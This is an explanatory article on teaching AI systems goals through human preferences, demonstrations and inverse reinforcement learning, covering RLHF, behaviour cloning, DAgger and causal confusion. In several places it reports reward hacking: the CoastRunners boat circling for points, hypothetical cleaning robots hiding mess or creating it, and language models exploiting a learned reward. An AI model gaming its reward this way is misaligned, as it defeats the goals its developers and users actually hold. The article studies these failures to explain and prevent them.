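# Learning goals from human preferences and imitation instead of writing them down

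## Why goals are learned from people instead of written down

Learning from human preferences and learning by imitation are two ways to train an AI system without a written definition of success. In imitation, the system copies records of people doing the task. In preference learning, people judge what the system has done, usually by picking the better of two attempts, and a program turns their judgements into a score used to train the system further. The alternative is for the developer to write an explicit specification of success as a formula, definition or program. Explicit specifications work well for Go, where the rules determine who has won, but badly for many tasks that any adult can do, such as cleaning a table.

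### A reward for a clean table

Developers who write the goal down mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system receives an observation (for a robot, perhaps a camera image and the angles of its joints) and takes an action. The rule that chooses the action is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One run produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. A reward function gives a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers along the trajectory is the return. In the notation of OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, π is the policy, τ a trajectory and R(τ) its return, and training searches for the policy that makes

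J(π) = E[R(τ)]

as large as possible, where E means the average over the trajectories that π produces. So everything the developer wants from the robot has to find its way into R. Anything missing from R counts for nothing.

Suppose a developer wants a robot to clean a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why the reward is hard to write. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, which provide only pixels and joint angles, while "clean" describes the table itself. A developer could subtract a point for every stain-coloured pixel in the camera image, but the robot would then earn full reward either by wiping the table or by pointing the camera at the wall.

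*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates such failures with a fictional office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new messes. A designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach when it gets more cleaning done and reward it for using bleach, but the robot can then pour bleach down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A reward that covers only cleaning also gives the robot no reason to avoid knocking over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but that would not protect the electrical sockets, the walls or anything else left off the list.

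Amodei and colleagues note that there is always some reward function over actions and observations that matches the true objective, but this function often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice.

A reward formula can include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot whose owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. If the developer simplifies by counting every room as 1, the attic and bedroom together score 2 and the kitchen scores 1, although the owner values the pair at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. In this example, the simplified reward is open to "hacking" exactly when there are two sets of rooms that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the opposite way. This test is of limited use to a developer because it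 requires the true reward, which the developer could not write down.

A robot could be rewarded for the outcome alone, with 1 for a clean table and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that this kind of reward matches the task but is hard to learn from, since a robot that starts by flailing may never receive a 1. Experts therefore usually replace it with a denser reward, which they find by ad hoc trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that such reshaping tends to reward behaviours that accompany success but have no value in themselves.

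Someone also has to decide when to give the reward of 1. *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robotics paper, includes a table-wiping task whose written success criterion is that the robot must put the sponge back and the visible stain must be "sufficiently removed". A human grader can apply that criterion, but no sensor measures whether a stain has been removed "sufficiently".

Two written measures of the same task can even rank robots in opposite orders. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests robot policies on physical robots, reports both a success rate and a graded score. On "wipe the table", one version of a model called π0.5 never succeeded but scored 46, while another succeeded in 10% of runs but scored 28. The reported success rates for single tasks are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten runs per task, so the difference could be luck. Still, anyone choosing between the two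 versions would first have to decide what they wanted from the robot.

### The boat that circled for points

The standard example of a written reward that failed comes from a video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training a system on CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the system raced.

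The trained boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle there, timing its path to knock the targets over just as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

This failure differs from that of the robot with its camera to the wall. The game's scoring counted every target correctly, but the developers had picked the wrong quantity to measure. They could overlook this because people trying to win a race tend to earn points as they make progress.

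The CoastRunners failure may reflect only a careless choice of reward, easy to spot in a single replay. It may also be easy to repair, since a reward for progress along the course is an obvious next thing to try. The table task is harder because there is no obvious formula to try next. Amodei and colleagues concede that in simple systems developers can often correct such errors as they go, but argue that the errors have general causes, including goals that sensors only partly capture, so competence alone will not eliminate them.

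Clark and Amodei proposed two remedies that don't require a written goal. A system could learn to imitate human players, and since nearly all of them try to finish the course, it would too. Or a person could watch the boat and rate its runs, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

### Defining, demonstrating and recognising

People can sometimes demonstrate or recognise a behaviour that they can't define. Someone may be unable to define a clean table in terms a computer can evaluate, but still be able to clean one and to tell at a glance whether somebody else has. An explicit specification requires people to define the behaviour, while imitation only requires them to demonstrate it, and comparisons only require them to recognise it.

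The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes imitation learning as acquiring a skill by observing or emulating an expert's demonstrations. A demonstration is a record of the expert at work. The simplest way to use one is to train the policy to predict what the expert did in each situation, so the developer doesn't have to write down what the expert was trying to achieve.

Learning goals from people requires skilled labour. In *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), operators steered a robot by remote control through 200 cleaning runs of about a minute and a half each. They then recorded another 50 runs of about two minutes each, in which they took over from a partly trained robot to correct it. That comes to nearly seven hours of recordings for one chore, not counting the time spent resetting the scene between runs and labelling individual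 frames by hand. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, such models still learn primarily from data that people collect this way. The company finds it easy to make a robot succeed about half the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to make it succeed every time.

Some tasks are also too hard for people to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which a person can watch but hardly control. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

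Comparisons require much less of people. In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips of a second or two each, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. People could not have supplied the reward directly, because they would have had to score all of the system's experience, which can run to hundreds or thousands of hours in reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the human choices and used it to score the behaviour instead. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For one Atari game, the researchers estimated that the human labour cost about $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage), compared with $25 for computing.

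The paper aims to let people "communicate complex goals" to reinforcement learning systems "without a well-specified reward function". Its introduction says the method should handle tasks in which people can only recognise the right behaviour, work with teachers who are not experts, and scale to large problems without taking much of anyone's time. The results were encouraging by that standard. Under an hour of human comparisons taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious formula. The approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit it with a decisive role in making large language models do what people want.

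However, people can only judge what they can observe. Someone comparing photographs of two tables, for example, cannot tell which one is sticky. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large motor forces. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because the forces do not show in video clips, so judges could not have conveyed it.

| Source of the goal | What it asks of people | When to choose it |
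|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Doing the task well, often for hours, through controls that the system can copy | An expert can do the task, and expert level is good enough |
| Comparisons | Many quick judgements of which attempt is better | People know a good result when they see one but cannot define it or produce it, and what matters is visible to them |
| A written rule | Stating success or the limit exactly, and looking for loopholes beforehand | A program can check the answer, or a law or safety limit fixes what is forbidden |

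### When a written rule is still better

The first kind of case in which a rule works better is a question with a right answer, such as who is president of the United States. Asking people to vote on answers to that question, or on whether a sum is correct, mostly adds expense and mistakes. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts that question with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He printed poems from two chatbots, and it is hard to say which is better, or even how to decide.

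Prohibitions are the other case. *Reward is not enough* (2022) uses the example of a kitchen robot to argue that the designer must impose them from outside, because the robot has to know beforehand what it must not do. This is a convincing argument against trial and error, since a robot should not have to learn by practice to keep wet mops away from electrical outlets, a hazard Amodei and colleagues describe. But it establishes only that the knowledge has to come from people, who can also provide it through demonstrations and comparisons. The better reason to write down a legal limit is that an inspector can read it, and a developer can have a separate program block the forbidden action whatever the policy selects. Written limits cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list, so the problem of the vase remains.

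Most developers mix these sources. Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours, corrections to refine them and the robot's own practice to perfect them. Developers of language models also write principles and scoring rubrics in ordinary language and have a model apply them, which combines written rules with learned judgement.

### What the human data leave open

Kaufmann and colleagues think human feedback often comes closer to the true objective than a hand-written reward does, but they report that researchers disagree about how far it solves the problem. Much of that disagreement is about three questions.

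Demonstrations can fit more than one goal. In the table-wiping task of *Learning from Failure*, the stain always sits near the centre of the table, so demonstrations recorded in that set-up would fit "rub the middle of the table" as well as "remove the stain". Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a related practical problem with pooling recordings from different robots, strategies and levels of skill. Simply merging the data gave poor results, and the company had to attach further information, such as the speed and quality of each run and pictures of the intended next state, to "disambiguate the behavior".

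Labels from people can be wrong, because an expert can perform badly and a judge can overlook a flaw. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption covers slips of attention but not errors that all the judges share. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the worry that a system could learn to exploit errors of judgement.

Training can exploit loopholes in a learned reward, as it can in any other reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes language models whose text scored very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters. Even perfect labels would not determine what the trained system pursues. Suppose the learned reward measures stain removal exactly, but every stain in training is in the middle of the table. A policy that just rubs the middle gets full reward every time,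 so training does not correct it. The flaw shows up under distribution shift, when the system meets situations that differ from those in training, such as a stain near the edge.

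## Training a system to copy an expert

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a policy learns to predict what the expert did. The developer splits recordings of the expert into pairs, each with a situation (such as a camera image) and the action the expert took in it, and trains the policy on them. Once the trained policy is in control, its own actions help determine which situations it meets.

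For the training step, developers commonly use the log loss. If x is a situation, a the expert's action and π(a | x) the probability that the policy gives to that action, training searches for the policy that makes

Σ log(1 / π(a | x))

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every recorded pair. This is the same as making the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. If a driver brakes where the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the policy gave it only 0.01, the pair adds 4.6.

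### A van that learned to steer

An early success was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN*, a paper its developer, Pomerleau, presented in 1988, describes how he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a person's driving. Each image came with the steering direction that would take the van back to the middle of the road. The van then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but he noted that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to see how to get back to the middle after a mistake.

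Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that did copy a person. While someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes, the network trained on the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the person's steering direction. It could then steer along the same road, and along stretches it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

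A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show the van drifting towards the verge or the driver steering it back. Pomerleau's software created these missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look from up to 1.25 metres to either side, or with the van pointing up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. This worked because Pomerleau knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, and because a formula can express how to get back to the middle of a road. Transforming images wouldn't give a developer the right next action for a robot that has just dropped a plate.

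The training data also included the driver's mistakes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau kept a store of 200 training images and replaced 15 at a time. Ten of those he removed were the images on which the network already did best, so that a long straight stretch would not crowd out the bends. He picked the other five at random. The network could never learn to predict the driver's brief steering mistakes, so images of them would otherwise have piled up.

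### How small slips add up

Suppose a copier makes a wrong move at one step in a thousand, and the task takes 100 steps. If it recovers at once, each slip spoils one step, and the expected damage is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. Now suppose that a slip ruins everything that follows, as when a car leaves the road. A slip at the first step costs 100 steps, a slip at the second costs 99, and so on, which gives about

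0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5 steps.

The exact figure is 4.9, because a second slip in a run that is already ruined costs nothing more. The difference between the two cases widens quickly as tasks get longer:

| Steps in the task | Expected bad steps if the copier recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

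Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a general bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved for this problem. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let C be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, and let ε be the rate at which the copy π departs from the expert π\* in the situations the expert meets. Then

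C(π) ≤ C(π\*) + T²ε.

With the numbers above, the extra cost is at most 10 steps, so the ruined runs of the example come to about half of the worst case. A second bound applies when mistakes are repairable. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost, provided the expert takes over afterwards, then

C(π) ≤ C(π\*) + uTε.

With u = 1, the second bound gives the 0.1 steps of the forgiving case, and with u = T it is no better than the first. However, ε in the second bound is the error rate in situations that the copy itself gets into. A developer who has only recordings of the expert can't measure that rate, so a low error rate on the recordings is not enough to guarantee the better bound.

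Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect the missing examples. The developer trains a first policy on the expert's runs, lets it act, and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developer adds the new pairs to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, so that the data do not fill up with situations caused by mistakes a better policy would never make.

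DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. Ordinary cloning from a human player did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of roughly 1,000 images each, and it never fell off after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because it had no example to follow there. With DAgger, it learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

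Running a half-trained policy is harmless in a video game, but on a real road or in a real bathroom someone has to step in. The operators who corrected the toilet-cleaning robot took over from it instead of labelling its situations afterwards. Their recordings begin where the robot was going wrong, and recordings of good cleaning don't include those situations.

### Why text is easier to clone than movement

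For years the standard view was that cloning could need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length, and that interactive methods such as DAgger were the way out. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that part of this pessimism came from the loss function. Earlier analyses counted wrong actions step by step. Foster and colleagues analysed the log loss and asked how often a whole run contains any departure from the expert. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the copy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

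8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the most reward that a run can earn. The length of the run does not appear. If reward accrues at every step, R itself grows with length, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

The proof is based on the first step where the copy departs from the expert. Until then, both have been through the same situations, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whether the copy or the expert is acting, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. In the example above, a slip rate of 0.001 means that about 9.5% of 100-step runs contain a slip. The proof gives an upper bound on that percentage, and the bound falls as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the runs are. The table of bad steps still holds for any given slip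 rate, but a longer task need not require more demonstrations to keep ruined runs rare.

The result holds only if the expert's way of acting is among the candidate policies. For the length to drop out of the formula, the policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do. If the expert varies their actions at random and reward accrues at every step, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that under their conditions no interactive method can do better in every case, but they expect interaction to help in practice. For instance, if an expert's first move is very hard to imitate but mistakes in imitating it are easy to fix one step later, DAgger can learn the fix, while cloning has to learn the first move itself.

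The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Longer runs did not make cloning worse for a simulated walking figure or a player of the Atari game BeamRider. They did make it worse in a toy language task, closing nested brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated policy.

Robot arms are harder to train this way because a copied movement is always off by a little, whereas a word or a button press can match the expert's choice exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the machine damps disturbances on its own and the expert is smooth and predictable, provided the learned policy is also a smooth, deterministic function of the current situation. Their proof uses two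 machines, each with its own expert, that can't be told apart from the few recordings available. The corrections that steady one machine destabilise the other, and although doing nothing would keep both steady, the policy would then not be copying the expert. A better training algorithm applied to the same recordings does not remove the problem, because it comes from the form of the policy.

In a simulation built on this construction, plain cloning drifted increasingly far from the expert's path. Eventually, sending the machine random commands or no commands worked better than any of the learned policies. These are worst cases, though. The walking figure in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way.

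Simchowitz and colleagues also explain why some common robotics techniques work. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions (four or eight in their simulation) before taking in a new observation. Another is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into an action. Both fall outside the class of smooth, deterministic policies, and both reduced the drift in the simulation. Robot builders had usually justified such policies by saying that experts solve a task in several ways, but the simulated expert had only one. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images achieved.

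### Copying the brake light

A system that copies an expert can also learn the wrong rule while making no mistakes on the expert's recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical cloned drivers with identical networks. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees only the road, and it drives better despite having less information. Because the light is always on when the expert brakes in the recordings, the first network may learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives by itself, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

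To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained policies to copy simulated experts on two control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some of the policies an extra input, the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so this input predicts the next action well. The policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the others but played worse.

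De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' published results for driving in a simulated city from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove only about half as far, 145 against 269 in the study's units, and needed an average of 2.9 human interventions against 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though the margins of error were so wide that these figures would prove little by themselves. Developers therefore have to test a copy by letting it drive. Recordings held back from training cannot expose this fault, because the misleading cues in them still match the expert's actions.

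Pomerleau had run into a similar problem decades earlier. He trained one ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The van drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left, because the network had relied on the ditch more than on the road. He had also foreseen a problem close to the brake light case. In the 1988 version, one input indicated whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output indicated the same for the current image. The answer hardly ever changes between images, so the network could have learned to copy the input to the output. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input at random during early training.

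As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues first train a single network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs switched off. This gives them a different copy of the expert for every guess about which inputs matter. They then test the guesses either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the copies disagree most, or by letting the copies act and comparing the total reward of each run. A regression on the results shows which inputs to keep. On the two control tasks, letting the copies act brought them most of the way back to normal performance after tens of runs. This method also helped on all three Atari games, where asking the expert did not.

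De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only in simple, artificial settings. The version that worked best also needs a score for each run, and the main attraction of imitation was that the developer didn't have to supply one. They had a fair reason for using a score, since nobody can put a human driver into a dangerous situation just to see what the driver would do.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the dashboard brake light as a case of hidden confounding. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. A learner that misses the hazard sees that the braking and the light go together, but not why. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the learner away from misleading cues. This should help with the brake light, which a driver rarely looks at, but less with a cue that the driver sees and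 disregards.

### Supervised fine-tuning: copying written answers

Developers of language models use behaviour cloning but call it supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the same log loss as before. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT this way first, then used people's comparisons of answers.

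The analysis by Foster and colleagues fits language models better than robot arms, since tokens are discrete and a language model uses the same parameters for each one. It is still an idealisation, because human writers do not answer the same prompt in the same words every time. The favourable result for a perfectly consistent expert therefore does not carry over directly.

A more basic difficulty is that the loss counts every token equally, whether or not the reader cares about it. Suppose the user wanted a date, which takes up one token of a 200-token answer, and the model gives the correct date a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 199 tokens 0.9. Raising the 199 from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the loss by about 10.8, while learning the date almost perfectly lowers it by only 4.6. Matching the writer's phrasing therefore reduces the loss more than learning the fact does. The model picks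 up the writers' usual length, tone and fondness for lists along with whatever skill the answers show. It also picks up their errors, so if most of the writers believe the same false thing, training makes the false answer the likely one.

A fine-tuned model can also learn to make claims that it has no grounds for. Suppose a writer is asked when a small library opens, looks it up, and answers "at half past nine". The training example includes the question and the answer but not the search. If the model has no other information about the library, it can learn from this example to answer such questions with a precise time in a confident tone. The better answer for the model would have been that it doesn't know, but the writer did know and had no reason to write that.

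This resembles the brake light example. In the training data, a precise detail early in an answer is evidence that the writer knew the subject, so it makes sense for the rest to be precise too. When the model writes the answer, the detail is its own guess and doesn't show that it knows the subject, yet it may build on the detail as if an informed person had written it. Developers can reduce the problem by finding out what the model knows and having people write "I don't know" as the answer to everything else. Those people would be labelling the learner's situation instead of their own, like the expert in Ross and colleagues' work.

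### Robots that practise after copying

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, slightly overstates the difficulty of outperforming the demonstrator by treating the quality of the demonstrations as a hard limit on what a robot can achieve through imitation alone. A copy trained on many demonstrations can average out an expert's occasional mistakes, much as Pomerleau's random replacement kept a driver's brief errors from accumulating. But it can't average out a habit that all the demonstrators share, such as moving slowly because the remote controls are awkward.

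Pure trial and error isn't limited by an expert's skill, but it takes an enormous amount of practice. The review cites QT-Opt, an early system that learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 attempts on real robots.

To train π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence starts from demonstrations and combines them with corrections and practice through a method called RECAP. Alongside the policy, the company trains a value function, a network that estimates how well a run is likely to go from its current state. Comparing the estimates before and after an action shows whether the action helped. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 60% chance of success, and the estimate rises to 80% after it grips a sleeve. The grip has a positive "advantage" because it went better than expected. If the estimate had fallen to 30%, the advantage would have been negative.

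RECAP labels each action "good" or "bad", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and gives the label to the policy as an extra input. The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, but it now also learns to distinguish good actions from bad ones. To get good behaviour, the developer sets the label to "good". The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts, which plain cloning would copy unless someone removed them. Earlier work strengthened the label's influence while the robot was running, but Physical Intelligence warns that doing this too much can cause extreme, aggressive movements.

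The review reports that RECAP raised success at folding laundry from 60% with demonstrations alone to over 90% after several rounds of practice. This would be a large gain, but the figure deserves some caution because the review's description of the method doesn't match Physical Intelligence's. The review describes a simpler procedure, in which a separate model judges each attempt and the failures are thrown away, while Physical Intelligence describes a method that learns from both good and bad actions. In either version, the robot outperforms its demonstrators only because something other than the demonstrations determines which attempts went well. So the developer again needs a reward, even if it is as simple as a record of whether the shirt ended up folded.

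### The expert's purpose stays unknown

The bound of Foster and colleagues helps explain the appeal of cloning. It holds for any reward function whose total stays between 0 and R, including one that nobody has written down. If the copy's runs are almost indistinguishable from the expert's, they must score almost as well under any such function.

But for the same reason, the copy carries no information about which parts of the behaviour mattered. Suppose everyone who demonstrates table-wiping taps the sponge on the rim of the bucket before starting. The tap may shake off water that would leave streaks, or it may be a habit. Cloning reproduces it either way, which does no harm until the robot has to work from a sink instead of a bucket. The bound also holds when the expert is bad at the task, such as a demonstrator who leaves half the stain. A developer who wants to copy only the actions that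 serve the expert's goal, or to do the job better than the expert, needs an estimate of that goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover it.

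## Inferring an expert's goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to earn that reward. This is more work than cloning, but the reward can still be useful in situations where copying the recorded actions would fail. For example, a table-wiping robot that had inferred the goal could work from a sink, even if the expert had worked from a bucket and tapped its rim.

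Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar argument about motorway driving. Copying an expert's exact path would not work because traffic differs on every trip. The driver's trade-offs between speed, following distance and lane changes are more likely to carry over. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they didn't believe they could write those trade-offs down as numbers.

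An inferred reward might also let a system outperform the demonstrator, for instance by fully removing a stain that the demonstrator only half wiped away. But the system then has to treat the leftover stain as a mistake rather than something the demonstrator wanted, and the recording doesn't show which it was.

### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easy case where the expert behaves optimally and the observer knows the expert's entire policy. Even then, many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

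Suppose someone choosing between the stairs and the lift always takes the stairs, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Any rewards that score the stairs at least as high as the lift fit this behaviour, such as 1 and 0 or 0.51 and 0.50. Ng and Russell pick the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which here gives the stairs 1 and the lift 0. This avoids the useless all-zero answer, and a computer can find the solution efficiently. But the method infers the same rewards for someone who barely prefers the stairs as for someone who can't stand the lift, because both behave the same way. The inferred strength of the preference therefore comes from the rule for choosing among rewards.

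### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do as well as the expert without recovering the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the right-hand lane:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features in situation s, and w is the list of unknown weights. The next step is to add up each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less by a factor γ per step, and to average over many runs:

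μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π). If the learned policy's totals μ(π) are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. So if the features cover everything the expert cared about, a car that hits others as rarely as the expert does and spends as much time in each lane is about as good as the expert, whatever the expert was trying to achieve.

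The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, then looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy so far. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The developer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or mix them by drawing one at random before each run so that the average totals match the expert's.

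In a test on a simulated motorway, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style. In the careful style, for example, both the human and the learned policy spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane. Two minutes per style is far less data than Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires. With the 15 features in this test, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 10% of the largest possible return, with 95% confidence, would take about 19,000 demonstrations.

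The inferred weights were less reliable than the driving. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The weights behind the learned policy included a small positive reward for collisions, and they penalised the right-hand lane almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28), although the style involved no preference between the two. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. These errors did no harm on the same road, but a policy trained on those weights might go out of its way to hit cars on a different one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover transfer to new settings, one of the main reasons for inferring a reward.

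A second test supports the claim that a reward is a compact description of a task. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards in a few regions, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than simple forms of copying to come close to the expert's performance. One of these simple forms repeated the expert's action in squares the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The test gave inverse reinforcement learning an advantage, though, because the features matched the rewarded regions exactly and the program was given the effects of every move.

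### Helicopters that flew better than their pilot

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, took a related approach to flips, rolls and other stunts, but inferred the pilot's intended path instead of a set of weights. For each manoeuvre, an expert pilot gave about ten demonstrations, and the researchers kept roughly the best five. Their program treated each one as an imperfect record of the same intended path, flown at a slightly different pace, and estimated that path from all of them. A plain average would have failed because the demonstrations ran at different speeds and the result might have been a path that no helicopter can fly.

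The researchers then chose a reward that penalised any departure from the estimated path. They also used the demonstrations to improve their model of how the helicopter responds during that manoeuvre. Teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour, and it flew as well as the pilot, often better. Coates, Abbeel and Ng had reported in an earlier paper, *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, that it outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in all cases. The helicopter also learned "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, from demonstrations of in-place flips.

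This is good evidence that a system can outperform an expert by inferring what the expert intended. But as with cloning, combining demonstrations removes only the errors that vary between them, so a bad habit that the pilot repeats on every flight would remain.

### Noisy rationality

Matching feature totals doesn't settle which policy to use, since many policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this by choosing the probabilities that match the expert's totals and otherwise favour no route over another. Technically, these are the probabilities with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. When actions have predictable results, they take the form

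P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z.

Here ζ is a whole route, f(ζ) lists its feature totals, and θ lists the weights. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over all the routes considered, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely. A reward higher by 1 makes a route about 2.7 times as likely, and a reward higher by 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. To fit the weights, the program adjusts them until the feature totals the formula predicts match the expert's. For example, if the expert drives more miles on motorways than predicted, the program raises the weight on motorway miles.

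Researchers call this model of behaviour noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. In this model, people make mistakes, but the more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it. Many versions multiply the reward by a number β that represents how reliably the person chooses well. Choices are random when β is 0 and almost perfect when it is very large.

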